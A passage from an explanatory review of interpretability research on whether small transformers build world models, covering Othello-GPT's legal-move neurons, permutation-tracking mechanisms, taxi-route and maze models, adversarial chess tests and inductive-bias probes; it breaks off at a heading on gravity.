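### Neurons for legal moves

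The evidence is broader for the step from the board to legal moves. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, a run of opposing discs starts next to the empty square and ends at one of the player's own discs. The report calls each such arrangement a board pattern and counts 1,036 of them.

If n squares lie beyond the empty square in some direction, that direction has n − 1 patterns, one for each possible length of the run. A corner has three directions with seven squares each, which gives 3 × 6 = 18 patterns. The total over all 64 squares is 1,036, but 76 of these are for the four centre squares, which are never empty, so only 960 can matter in play.

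The team treated each MLP neuron as a detector for a group of patterns that make the same move legal. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (how often a pattern is present when the neuron fires) and recall (how often the neuron fires when a pattern is present):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, neurons scoring this high covered 75.2 per cent of the patterns. With a threshold of 0.9 and fewer restrictions on which neurons counted, coverage rose to 90.6 per cent. If these are percentages of all 1,036 patterns, coverage of the 960 playable ones could be as high as 81 and 98 per cent.

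Removing these neurons had much smaller effects than their high F1 scores might suggest. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the move in question by an average of 1.5 per cent and changed the probability of other squares by 0.03 per cent. A small effect from removing one neuron is unsurprising, because several can support the same move. The F1 scores are therefore much better evidence of what the neurons detect than of how much the network depends on them.

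In layer 7, removing a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 per cent, so these neurons suppress legal moves. The team attributes this to the network's training on random games, in which every legal move is equally likely. If earlier layers give one legal move too much support, the last layer can lower its probability to match the others.

The report groups the pattern neurons with the A4 rule, but the A4 rule is only usually right, while a move is always legal when one of its board patterns is present. A complete set of perfect pattern detectors would therefore be the exact rule of the game, written out case by case. The argument for heuristics in the narrower sense depends more on rules like A4 and on what the report calls clock neurons.

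Clock neurons fire according to how many moves the players have made, regardless of which moves. They are unrelated to the Clock algorithm for modular addition. Tracking the move count can help with prediction because corner moves are impossible in the first few turns, and edge and corner moves become more likely later. A clock neuron can therefore favour plausible moves without using the board state, although the team had not yet worked out how the network uses these neurons.

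The team also suggested that heuristics could explain why Othello-GPT makes any mistakes. It predicts an illegal move once in 10,000 predictions (0.01 per cent), while a short program for the rules would never do so. Perhaps the mistakes occur in rare positions that the learned rules do not cover, but the interim report left this for later work. An exact procedure carried out with slightly noisy activations would also fail occasionally, so knowing which positions cause the errors would be more informative than knowing how many there are.

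### Later searches for rules

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the interim report, automated the search for rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how strongly the neuron fires. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in firing for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they held the neurons at their average firing strength.

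Singh and colleagues then tested whether the rules were specific. A move on H3, for example, may be legal because of a diagonal or because of a column. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, and compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only a different one did. Over all 60 squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7 per cent of the first group and 9.4 per cent of the second. The difference supports the labels. But in about 70 per cent of the first group, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability even though it should have depended on the neurons that were switched off, and the researchers infer that they are missing other mechanisms.

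The rule-based neurons were most common in layers 5 and 6, where the network computes legal moves from the board state. The study therefore strengthens the evidence for pattern neurons but provides less evidence about how the earlier layers compute that state.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), a post based on a bachelor's thesis, examines that earlier step. Maar found that most attention heads attend either to the current player's moves or to the opponent's, and that this pattern hardly changes from game to game. He proposed that they copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square.

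In one of his examples, the network wrongly represents D3 as white at move 18. At move 19, the attention layer corrects this, apparently by copying from the representation at move 16, which recorded that the disc had flipped to black. A simplified version of this copying process agreed with the real attention layers about a square's owner 81.8 per cent of the time. Different heads serve different regions of the board but do much the same thing, so the attention layers look less like a bag of unrelated rules.

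The MLPs would then only have to compute which discs the latest move flipped. Maar proposed that individual neurons do this, each for a run of a certain length and direction that ends at a certain square. He matched neurons to these rules, set every other neuron in a layer to its average activation, and checked whether the right discs still flipped. The result was no better than averaging all the neurons, except in later layers, where he had left many neurons unchanged.

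Maar calls this mild evidence against the bag-of-heuristics account, but notes that he tested only a specific set of rules and may have had a bug in his code. His rules required each disc in the run to have the right owner, so they did not include the A4 rule, which checks only whether two squares are occupied. His result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that single neurons flip discs by exact rules than against the looser rules the interim report described.

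### Why an exact circuit could look the same

A reader of the interim report raised the more basic objection that a fast parallel circuit for an exact algorithm also looks like a mass of local checks. The reader gave the example of a constant-depth adder, which adds two numbers in the same small number of steps however many digits the numbers have.

With the carrying method, longer numbers take more steps. A constant-depth adder works out all the carries at once. In decimal form, its test for a carry into the hundreds is:

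carry = (tens add up to 10 or more) or (tens add up to 9 and units add up to 10 or more)

In 147 + 255, for instance, the second condition produces the carry. The test for the thousands has three conditions, the next has four, and adding two 20-digit numbers takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 conditions in total. A researcher who examined this circuit would find 210 narrow checks and no part that carries from column to column. The circuit is always right, even though it might look like a bag of heuristics. Every check applies the same rule: a carry enters a column if some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on.

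Othello-GPT's limited depth strongly favors computing the board in parallel. A program that replays the game needs up to 60 updates in sequence, one per move, but the network has only eight layers. Attention can bring in results from earlier moves, but a layer can use only what lower layers have computed. The board after move 20 is finished around layer 5, which leaves only two layers to use it for move 21. The network therefore cannot have one component that repeatedly takes a finished board and flips the right discs. Nanda and colleagues make the same point about their "flipped" direction, which is what a move-by-move procedure would need.

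Singh and colleagues report that Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found linear representations of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, although deeper networks had stronger ones.

The objection works best for the pattern neurons. Like the adder's conditions, they are separate but exact, and they all follow from one description: choose a square, a direction and a length of run. The objection works less well for the A4 rule, which sometimes misfires, while the adder's checks never do. But the reader pointed out that parallel circuits may contain false branches that other parts have to suppress, so misfires alone do not prove that there is no algorithm. The A4 neuron's restriction to one column does not prove it either, because any circuit that checks the whole board at once needs separate parts for separate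 squares.

### Looking for a short description

For parallel circuits, the number of local checks therefore matters less than whether a short description generates them. Computer scientists face a similar problem because a circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so adding longer numbers requires a different circuit. If each circuit could be completely different, no single algorithm would be behind them, so computer scientists call a family of circuits uniform if one program can generate the circuit for every size. Othello-GPT has only one board size, but we can still ask whether a short program could generate its rules for every square.

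Othello's symmetry allows a direct test of whether the network's rules have a common description. Swapping rows and columns leaves the starting position unchanged, and so does turning the board by 180 degrees. Alone or combined, these operations turn a move on A4 into a move on D1, H5 or E8. If the rules have a common description, the A4 rule should have a counterpart for D1 that marks D2, D3 and D4 as "yours" whenever D2 and D3 are occupied, and that misfires in the positions matching those where the A4 rule does. Random games train the network equally on all four versions, so large differences between them would suggest that it learned each one separately.

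Finding all four would reduce the list of rules only to a quarter of its length, which could still leave hundreds. In a more demanding test, researchers would write a generating rule from the neurons for half of the board and use it to predict what the neurons for the other half detect. They could then replace the network's neurons with the generated ones and check whether it still predicts legal moves and makes its usual mistakes. Singh and colleagues fitted a separate decision tree to each neuron, so their results do not show whether a generating rule would pass this test.

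For the representation of the board, as opposed to its computation, there has been some progress. Reading 64 squares with three possible states takes 192 separate directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced these with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. The score for a square s having the state c is

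score = rₛᵀ B f_c

where B is a matrix that the probe computes from the activations. This probe also reached 99 per cent accuracy. When the researchers plotted the square vectors, the rows of the board lay in order along one curve and the columns along another, although the network had never received the layout of the board.

Their probe had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear one. Most of the reduction comes from removing a redundancy, because two directions are enough to distinguish three states. A linear probe without that redundancy would need 65,536 parameters, and sharing structure between squares reduces that number by only about 14 per cent. Lee and colleagues also changed several squares at once and got almost no errors in the predicted moves, but linear probes did equally well, and the researchers had tried many edit strengths on each test case. The layout suggests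 that the network encodes the squares systematically, but it does not show that the rules for computing their owners are systematic too.

The interventions leave little doubt that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to predict moves, at least for most of the game. How it computes the board is much less certain. The A4 rule, the changing estimates and the later corrections make the computation look piecemeal, but researchers have traced only one ownership rule in detail, and the way attention heads copy colours looks more general. "Bag of heuristics" is a reasonable working description of how the model computes the board, but the discovery of a short generating rule could still overturn it.

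## Tracking permutations, where two mechanisms solve one task

In permutation tracking, a model receives a series of rearrangements and has to give the order of the objects after each one. The task is much simpler than Othello, and theorists had already described several ways for a transformer to solve it, so researchers knew what to look for inside the network. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on this task and found that they consistently learned one of two mechanisms. (The first author is Belinda Li, not the Kenneth Li of the Othello-GPT study.)

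### Three objects and four swaps

Suppose that three objects start in the order ABC and that four swaps follow:

| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two | BAC |
| Swap the last two | BCA |
| Swap the first two | CBA |
| Swap the last two | CAB |

The sequence of moves matters. Swapping the last two objects before the first two would have given CAB after two moves, not BCA.

A permutation's parity is even if it takes an even number of swaps to produce and odd if it takes an odd number. No permutation is both. Of the six orders of three objects, ABC, BCA and CAB are even, while BAC, ACB and CBA are odd. Four swaps always produce an even order, so parity alone rules out half the answers. With five objects, it leaves 60 of the 120 orders.

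A move may also rearrange several objects at once, in which case the parity of the result depends on how many of the moves were odd:

parity of the result = number of odd moves modulo 2

Parity is easy to compute because it doesn't depend on the order of the moves. It never rules out the right answer, but it isn't enough to identify that answer. Parity alone is therefore a heuristic, much like "the answer ends in 4" in addition.

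### Combining moves in a tree

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 moves, for three objects and for five, and used 90 per cent of them to train models to predict the objects' order after every move. Most experiments began with Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text. Others used GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes, with and without such pretraining.

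Like Othello-GPT, a 12-layer model has too few layers to apply 100 moves one at a time. The associative algorithm avoids this problem by combining the moves with each other before applying them to the objects. In the example, swapping the first two objects and then the last two moves the front object to the back, and the third and fourth swaps do the same. The model can work out both pairs in the same layer and combine them in the next, so it doesn't need to compute the order after the first or third swap. Moving the front object to the back twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB.

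Each additional layer doubles the number of moves the model can combine, from two to four to eight. Seven layers can combine 128 moves, more than enough for the training sequences.

In the parity-associative algorithm, early layers compute the parity of the final order from all the moves at once. Later layers use a tree to work out which of the orders with that parity is the final one.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

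Li and colleagues predicted what probes and activation patching would show under each candidate mechanism. Under both mechanisms they found, the longest sequence for which a probe can recover the full order should about double with each layer. If the model carried out one move per layer, that length would grow by one move per layer instead. The trained models roughly followed the doubling pattern.

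A probe for parity distinguishes the two mechanisms. It succeeded from the early layers in parity-associative models, but in associative models it failed at every layer or succeeded only at the last. For three objects, the probe for the full order in a parity-associative model gave the right answer a probability of about one third after roughly the second layer, as expected if the model had narrowed the six possible orders to three.

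For the patching test, the researchers changed the first move of a sequence, which changed the final order. They then ran the changed sequence but restored the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to a chosen point. In the early layers of an associative model, restoring a few positions brought back the original answer. As the layers combine more moves, information about the first move spreads to later positions, so the number of positions they had to restore grew exponentially with depth.

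When the two sequences led to orders of the same parity, parity-associative models showed the same pattern as associative models. Otherwise, restoring the earlier positions after about layers 3 to 5 produced an answer with the wrong parity, because the final position had already received the parity of the changed sequence.

The researchers also found attention heads that attend mainly to odd moves, which are the ones a model has to count to compute parity. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd moves than to even ones. The highest average scores were:

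| Task | Associative model | Parity-associative model |
|---|---|---|
| Three objects | 3.3% | 90.1% |
| Five objects | 5.9% | 83.6% |

Each model fell into the same group under probing as under patching. This is good evidence for two distinct mechanisms, but Li and colleagues note that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient for the algorithms they describe. The second stage of the parity-associative algorithm is the least certain part. With three objects, the six orders form a triangular prism in the model's activations, with the even orders at one end and the odd orders at the other. With five objects, the activations cluster by the position of the first object but do not visibly separate all 120 orders. The researchers suspect that this stage is brittle and may rely on heuristics or memorisation.

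### Exact shortcuts and heuristics

The tree is a shortcut because it skips the step-by-step simulation, but it can still be exact. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied shortcuts for all systems that have a finite number of states and change state with each input. They define a shortcut as a solution that reproduces every state correctly using a number of layers that grows more slowly than the sequence length. They proved that a transformer can always do this by combining steps in a tree, which takes a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the length.

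Some tracking tasks, such as tracking three objects, need only a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. The method for three objects uses parity. Any rearrangement of three objects amounts to swapping the first two or leaving them alone, and then moving the front object to the back (a rotation) zero, one or two times. A sequence of rearrangements therefore becomes a list of swaps and rotations. A swap reverses the direction of the rotations that follow it, so a rotation counts as +1 after an even number of swaps and −1 after an odd number. The sum of these values modulo 3 and the parity of the number of swaps determine the final order.

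In the example, "swap the last two" becomes a swap of the first two followed by one rotation. The list then has four swaps, with rotations after the second and fourth. Both rotations count as +1, so the total is 2, and two rotations turn ABC into CAB. A transformer can compute such running totals for all positions at once. Parity alone is a heuristic, but here it is one step of an exact method. Li and colleagues found no sign that their models had learned this method, even for three objects.

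Liu and colleagues proved that no fixed number of layers is enough to track permutations of five objects in sequences of every length. The proof assumes that the network has reasonable size and precision, and that two classes of circuit are different, as most computer scientists believe.

An exact shortcut skips steps but gives the right answer for every input in its domain, whereas a heuristic leaves out part of the rule. Failure on longer inputs does not distinguish them, because an exact shortcut's domain may also have a length limit. For example, a tree with seven layers is exact for up to 128 moves and loses the earliest moves after that. Errors within the domain are more informative, especially if they depend on something that the correct rule ignores.

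Trained networks can fall between the two. Liu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 tasks, using sequences of 100 inputs. On every task with a finite number of states, including tracking five objects, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. An accuracy of 99 per cent is not exact, and they did not establish which method the networks had learned.

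They also showed that a network that learns an exact method from examples can fail on inputs unlike those examples. To find the parity of a list of ones and zeros, a network can count the ones with attention and use an MLP to decide whether the count is odd. If half the inputs are ones on average, more than 99 per cent of lists of 100 inputs contain between 35 and 65 ones. An MLP that has learned the right answer for those counts may still fail on a count of 90. In their tests, accuracy fell when ones were more or less common than in training, and when the lists were longer. Accuracy remained perfect for an LSTM, an older type of network that updates its state one input at a time, and for transformers trained to write out the intermediate states and to favour recent inputs.

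### Did the circuit predict the failures?

The models that Li and colleagues trained were accurate on sequences up to about the length of those in training, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer ones. In associative models, accuracy on parity and on the full order dropped below 98 per cent at the same sequence length. In parity-associative models, accuracy on the full order dropped below 98 per cent at a shorter length than accuracy on parity. The associative models generally handled longer sequences better.

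The two-stage account explains why a model that computes parity separately can still get parity right at lengths where it gets the full order wrong. But the circuit analysis did not predict that the full order would fail sooner in such a model than in an associative one. The researchers observed this and then explained it by the brittle second stage. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), an article about the study, Belinda Li says that models which use a heuristic early in training build it into their mechanism and tend to generalise worse.

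In later experiments, the researchers saved time by classifying models by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full probing and patching patterns. By this measure, GPT-2 models split about evenly between the mechanisms, while Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if not. Training pretrained Pythia models to predict parity first consistently moved them to the parity-associative group, but a model that has practised parity might do better on parity than on the full order whatever its mechanism. Because this method already uses generalisation to identify the mechanism, these runs cannot serve as independent evidence that the mechanism determines how well a model generalises.

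The researchers' one prediction about training failed. They expected that starting with short sequences would favour the associative algorithm, because parity might be less useful there. Of five GPT-2 models trained on sequences of 10, 25, 50 and then 100 moves, two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. After training on 25 moves, all five handled that length perfectly, but only the two associative models could also handle 50. A proper test would classify new models by patching at 25 moves, predict which will succeed at 50, and only then measure their accuracy.

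Liu and colleagues came closer to a prediction. Their design for a parity counter suggested that unusual counts would cause errors, and they then found such errors. But they derived the design from theory, not from a circuit they had found in the trained network.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, can say how accurate a model will be after it loses track. They trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on sequences of 100 moves. These models tracked the exact order for only a short stretch, but usually continued to get the parity right. If a model then guesses evenly among the orders with the right parity, its accuracy should be one divided by their number:

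| Objects | Orders with the right parity | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy when parity was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 33.33% | 33.32–33.39% |
| 4 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| 5 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

The prediction has no adjustable parameter, although it assumes that the model retains parity. Zhang and Li also found that, beyond the stretch that the models tracked exactly, shuffling the earlier moves barely changed their predictions. They proved that for long random sequences, no predictor that ignores the order of the moves can do noticeably better than this kind of guess.

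The account also works where parity gives no information. If every move is an even rearrangement of four objects, all 12 possible results are even. They still fall into three groups of four that a model can tell apart without using the order of the moves. One model identified the right group 99.96 per cent of the time but the exact arrangement only 24.98 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing within the right group.

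### Models trained on ordinary text

All these models were trained specifically on tracking tasks, and Li and colleagues gave theirs the correct order after every move. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) recast the task as Python code that shuffles variables, and found that transformers needed similarly frequent information about the state to learn it. Ordinary text rarely provides such information, so a language model trained on it may never learn either mechanism.

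Even current models have trouble with long sequences in behavioural tests. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when a program only assigned new values to variables. When the new value depended on the old one, or variables exchanged values, their accuracy fell sharply with length and came close to zero on the hardest problems. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 events in which rooms were swapped. By reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents, and five solved at most one. A decline in accuracy with length does not identify the mechanism, because both a tree with too few layers and a collection of heuristics would produce that decline.

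In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of pretrained models, mainly CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, described objects being added, removed or moved, and ended with "Box 1 contains the". At that last word in CodeLlama-13B, probes predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, where chance was about 50. Probes for the box that held each mentioned object were less than 30 per cent accurate, where chance was about 12. If the model applied the changes one by one, earlier states of the box would appear in earlier layers, but they did not. The model seems to gather the relevant facts only when it has to answer, without tracking the boxes step by step or building up the state through the layers.

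For removals, the model uses a heuristic. It marks the removed object with what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag, which makes the model less likely to name that object for any box. When they erased the tag at the object's name in the early layers, the model named the object again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no such effect. In the original test, the rule "never name a removed object" was always right, because each object appeared in only one box and was never put back.

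Tang and colleagues used this to predict failures in three situations that the original test did not include, and they wrote 300 prompts for each. The table shows the share of prompts on which the model wrongly treated the object as gone from every box.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that does not contain it, while another box does | 84% | 49% |
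| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The internal finding came before the behavioural test, and the prediction based on it held in five of the six cases. In the first two situations, erasing the remove tag at the best single layer also corrected 59 to 74 per cent of the failures. It corrected only 24 per cent of CodeLlama-13B's failures with the returning peach, where the model also has to work out which event came last. Llama-3.1-70B almost always got the returning peach right, so the tag cannot be its only way of handling removals.

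## Taxi routes and planetary orbits, where accuracy hides an incoherent model

In the study of boxes and their contents, researchers found a rule inside a model and used it to predict where the model would fail. Other researchers started by looking for failures, using behavioural tests of whether a model's predictions are all consistent with one world. The best-known tests used taxi routes and planetary orbits. In both, the models predicted almost perfectly but failed in ways that a good model of the city or of gravity should not. Researchers later looked inside some of these models and disputed what the failures mean.

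### Two tests from automata theory

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the world behind a set of sequences as a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states in which the current state and the next input determine the next state. In a city, the states are the intersections and the inputs are the turns.

A toy map has a single street with five intersections, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east. A taxi starts at 1 and moves one intersection east (E) or west (W) at a time. Both moves are legal everywhere except at the two ends.

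The usual test checks whether a model's most likely next move is legal. A model can do well on it without tracking the taxi's position. On a street with 1,000 intersections, a model that always allowed moves in both directions would be wrong only at the two ends.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, implies that for any two states in an automaton without redundant states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, which is a reason to look beyond the next move. For example, intersections 2 and 3 both allow E and W, so the next move cannot distinguish them, but WW is legal only from 3.

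The sequence compression test compares two routes that end in the same place. EEWE and EWEE both lead to intersection 3, so a model should allow the same continuations after both. The model fails if it allows WW after only one of them.

The sequence distinction test compares routes that end in different places. Among continuations of up to four moves, WW, WEWW and EWWW are legal from 3 but become illegal at their last move from 2. Recall is the share of these three that the model allows after a route to 3 and rejects after a route to 2. Precision is the share of the continuations the model uses to distinguish the two places that do distinguish them. Suppose the model uses WW and WEWW, misses EWWW, and wrongly adds EE, which is legal from both places. Its recall and precision are then both two-thirds.

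A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the researchers counted a continuation as allowed if every move in it had a probability above 1 per cent. To test compression, they sampled 30 continuations after one route of a pair, and the pair failed if the model disallowed any of them after the other route.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used data on taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets to generate three kinds of route through Manhattan: shortest paths, shortest paths after randomly changing the length of each street to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and the directions of travel, such as north or south-west. They trained a separate transformer on each kind of route, without giving it the map.

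For new pairs of start and destination, between 96 and 99 per cent of the models' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes really were the shortest. Linear probes read the current intersection correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. The scores on the new tests, where a perfect model would get 1, were much lower:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
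|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% (rounded) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% (rounded) | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% (rounded) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model passed the compression test every time when the researchers compared only the next turn, but only half the time when they compared whole continuations.

The threshold puts the shortest-path models at a disadvantage. They never saw a wasteful turn in training, so they would learn to give such turns a low probability whether or not the street exists. The detour test avoids this problem because any valid route to the destination counts. In one version, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones. With 1 per cent of turns replaced, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and with 10 per cent replaced it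 fell to 8 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74 per cent of the time with three-quarters replaced.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by each model's routes. An algorithm followed each route on the real map and, at each impossible turn, added whichever street made the largest number of following turns legal. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that left an intersection in the wrong direction and streets that would need flyovers. When the researchers instead inserted random errors into valid routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's errors were not just random mistakes in following a correct map.

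But a driver who has a correct map and has lost track of where he is will also try to turn into streets that don't exist, and his mistakes won't be random either. The comparison with random errors did not cover this case.

The researchers applied the same tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, while the one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 0.99 and 1.00 for distinction. Yet the board computation in the network trained on random games looked like a bag of heuristics. Passing these tests shows that a network's predictions are consistent, which a large enough collection of narrow rules can apparently achieve.

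Large language models could also solve a task and still fail the tests. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that fully specified who sat where, but it scored only 0.21 on the compression test, which measures whether a model treats different sets of statements as equivalent when they leave the same arrangements open.

### Inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model and concluded that its map is largely right but that the model sometimes fails to track its position.

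The researchers compared average activations to find a direction in the residual stream for each intersection. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could use the direction to tell with at least 90 per cent accuracy whether the taxi was there. To test whether the model uses these directions, they changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn led to the destination in at least one of the cases they tried, which is a lenient criterion.

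They tested the streets by inserting the direction for one intersection, giving the model a turn, and checking which intersection's direction grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. This is far better than the reconstructed map suggested, but it leaves nearly a quarter of the streets in doubt, and the test cannot show whether those failures come from the model or the intervention.

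Navigation also requires knowing where the destination is. The researchers found a circular representation of the destination's compass bearing. When they ablated this representation, the model still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

The researchers attribute the illegal turns to interference. The model represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a small part of the residual stream, so they overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make a different intersection the most active, and the model then favours turns that are legal there. This happened mainly on long journeys. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their destination, whereas the median in the test used to reconstruct the map was 32. The signal weakened sharply when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go, which was true of 0.1 per cent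 of ordinary states and 5.4 per cent of those in the test. Removing the noise cut the probability of illegal turns by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure.

The compression failures had a similar cause. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and 94 failed. In every pair, the model's activations encoded the correct shared intersection after both routes, and the failures arose later, during the long continuations. Even rare errors can cause a failure on this test. If each of 30 continuations has 50 turns, and the model gives a legal turn too low a probability once in 1,000 turns, independent errors would make it fail nearly four times in five (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ = 0.78).

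No formula generates Manhattan's streets, so even an ideal model would have to store them more or less one by one. A long list of separate entries is therefore not evidence of heuristics here. The test is whether the entries are consistent with each other, and in the random-walk model they mostly seem to be.

That model did best on the original tests, and models trained on shortest paths may work differently. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports that a navigation model trained on exploratory routes had, by layer 8, combined its past moves into a record of its position that was sufficient on its own. Models trained on shortest paths still depended on the list of past moves, even after fine-tuning had improved their generalisation. It remains unclear which rules led the Manhattan shortest-path model to find such good routes and then fail after a single detour.

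Maze-solving transformers also show that a model can have a sound internal map and still fail. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) gave their models each maze as a written list of connected squares, followed by a start and a target. Their two main models found the correct path 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of the time. These models only had to build a usable representation of the map in the prompt, whereas the taxi models had to infer the streets from routes.

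Attention heads in the first layer gather the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, and found features for individual connections. When they switched on a feature for a connection missing from the prompt, the model behaved as though the maze had that connection. Switching features off worked less well.

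The models could even handle mazes with more connections than the training mazes had when Spies and colleagues switched the features on directly, but they failed when given the same mazes as text, which made the prompts longer. The part of the model that finds a path could therefore handle these mazes, and the failure probably arose in reading the longer prompts. A purely behavioural test would have shown only that the models could not solve them.

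### Forcing illegal moves in chess

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves and built adversaries to search for rare failures that tests on random samples can miss. An adversary plays white, makes only legal moves, and succeeds if the model replies with an illegal one. The most effective adversary chose whichever legal move led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

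In ordinary tests, the models trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time. The best adversary succeeded in 97 per cent of games against a model trained on ten million random games. Even an opponent that chose legal moves at random succeeded in 67 per cent.

A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more reliable, with a failure rate below 40 per cent against the best adversary. But when each game began with 60 random legal moves, the rate rose to 86 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity think the model had looked reliable because its moves led to positions similar to those in its training data. It had learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones, so it gave fewer moves a substantial probability.

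None of the 24 models was sound, meaning that each replied illegally to at least one legal sequence. This standard is strict, since a single illegal reply fails it. Slight noise in an exact procedure could produce such replies, as it could Othello-GPT's rare mistakes, and an adversary would look for them. The high success rates after unfamiliar openings are more informative than the failures themselves, but they don't show which rules the models follow.

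The researchers also trained probes to read the board and found little sign that the models used it. Steering games towards positions that the probe misread was a weak way to make the models play illegal moves. When it did work against the model trained on ten million random games, the model's move was also illegal on the probe's version of the board about 86 per cent of the time.

This may not conflict with the experiments in which editing Othello-GPT's board changed its moves. The chess probes read only the last layer, after which no layer remains to use the board. The Othello edits changed the board in earlier layers, while the network still had to work out the legal moves. A chess model that had used its board in the middle layers could give the same results in these tests.

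### Learning a new task from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model relies on the states of its world when it learns something new. Their "inductive-bias probe" does not read activations, unlike the probes discussed so far. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others.

To apply the method to the toy street, researchers would randomly label each intersection 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 routes labelled by where they end, and record its predictions for other routes. They would do this 100 times, with new random labels each time. A model that extrapolates from the taxi's position should give the same label to routes that end in the same place, which is called respecting state. It should also not consistently give the same label to routes that end in different places, which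 is called distinguishing state. Each property is scored so that 0 is no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect.

The researchers used a line of five positions, much like this street. A transformer whose top predictions there were always legal scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. For Othello, the scores were 0.70 and 0.62.

The Othello scores are hard to interpret because a transformer with no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, which, taken at face value, means that learning Othello made the network worse at telling boards apart. Training on the game evidently taught the network something useful about the board that the test with random labels did not detect. When the new task was to say whether black or white had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per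 cent.

Vafa and colleagues then asked what the models relied on instead. Different Othello boards can allow the same next moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing such boards was 0.458, compared with 0.625 for boards with different legal moves, so it tended to group boards by their legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to write out the board, their incorrect boards often still had the right set of legal moves.

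The models may still represent more about the board than which moves are legal. The taxi model also represents intersections with the same legal turns by similar vectors, but a probe can still tell them apart. If Othello-GPT arranges its boards in the same way, fine-tuning on a few examples would tend to extend each label to other boards with the same legal moves, even though linear probes can recover the state of nearly every square.

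### A wrong law of gravity

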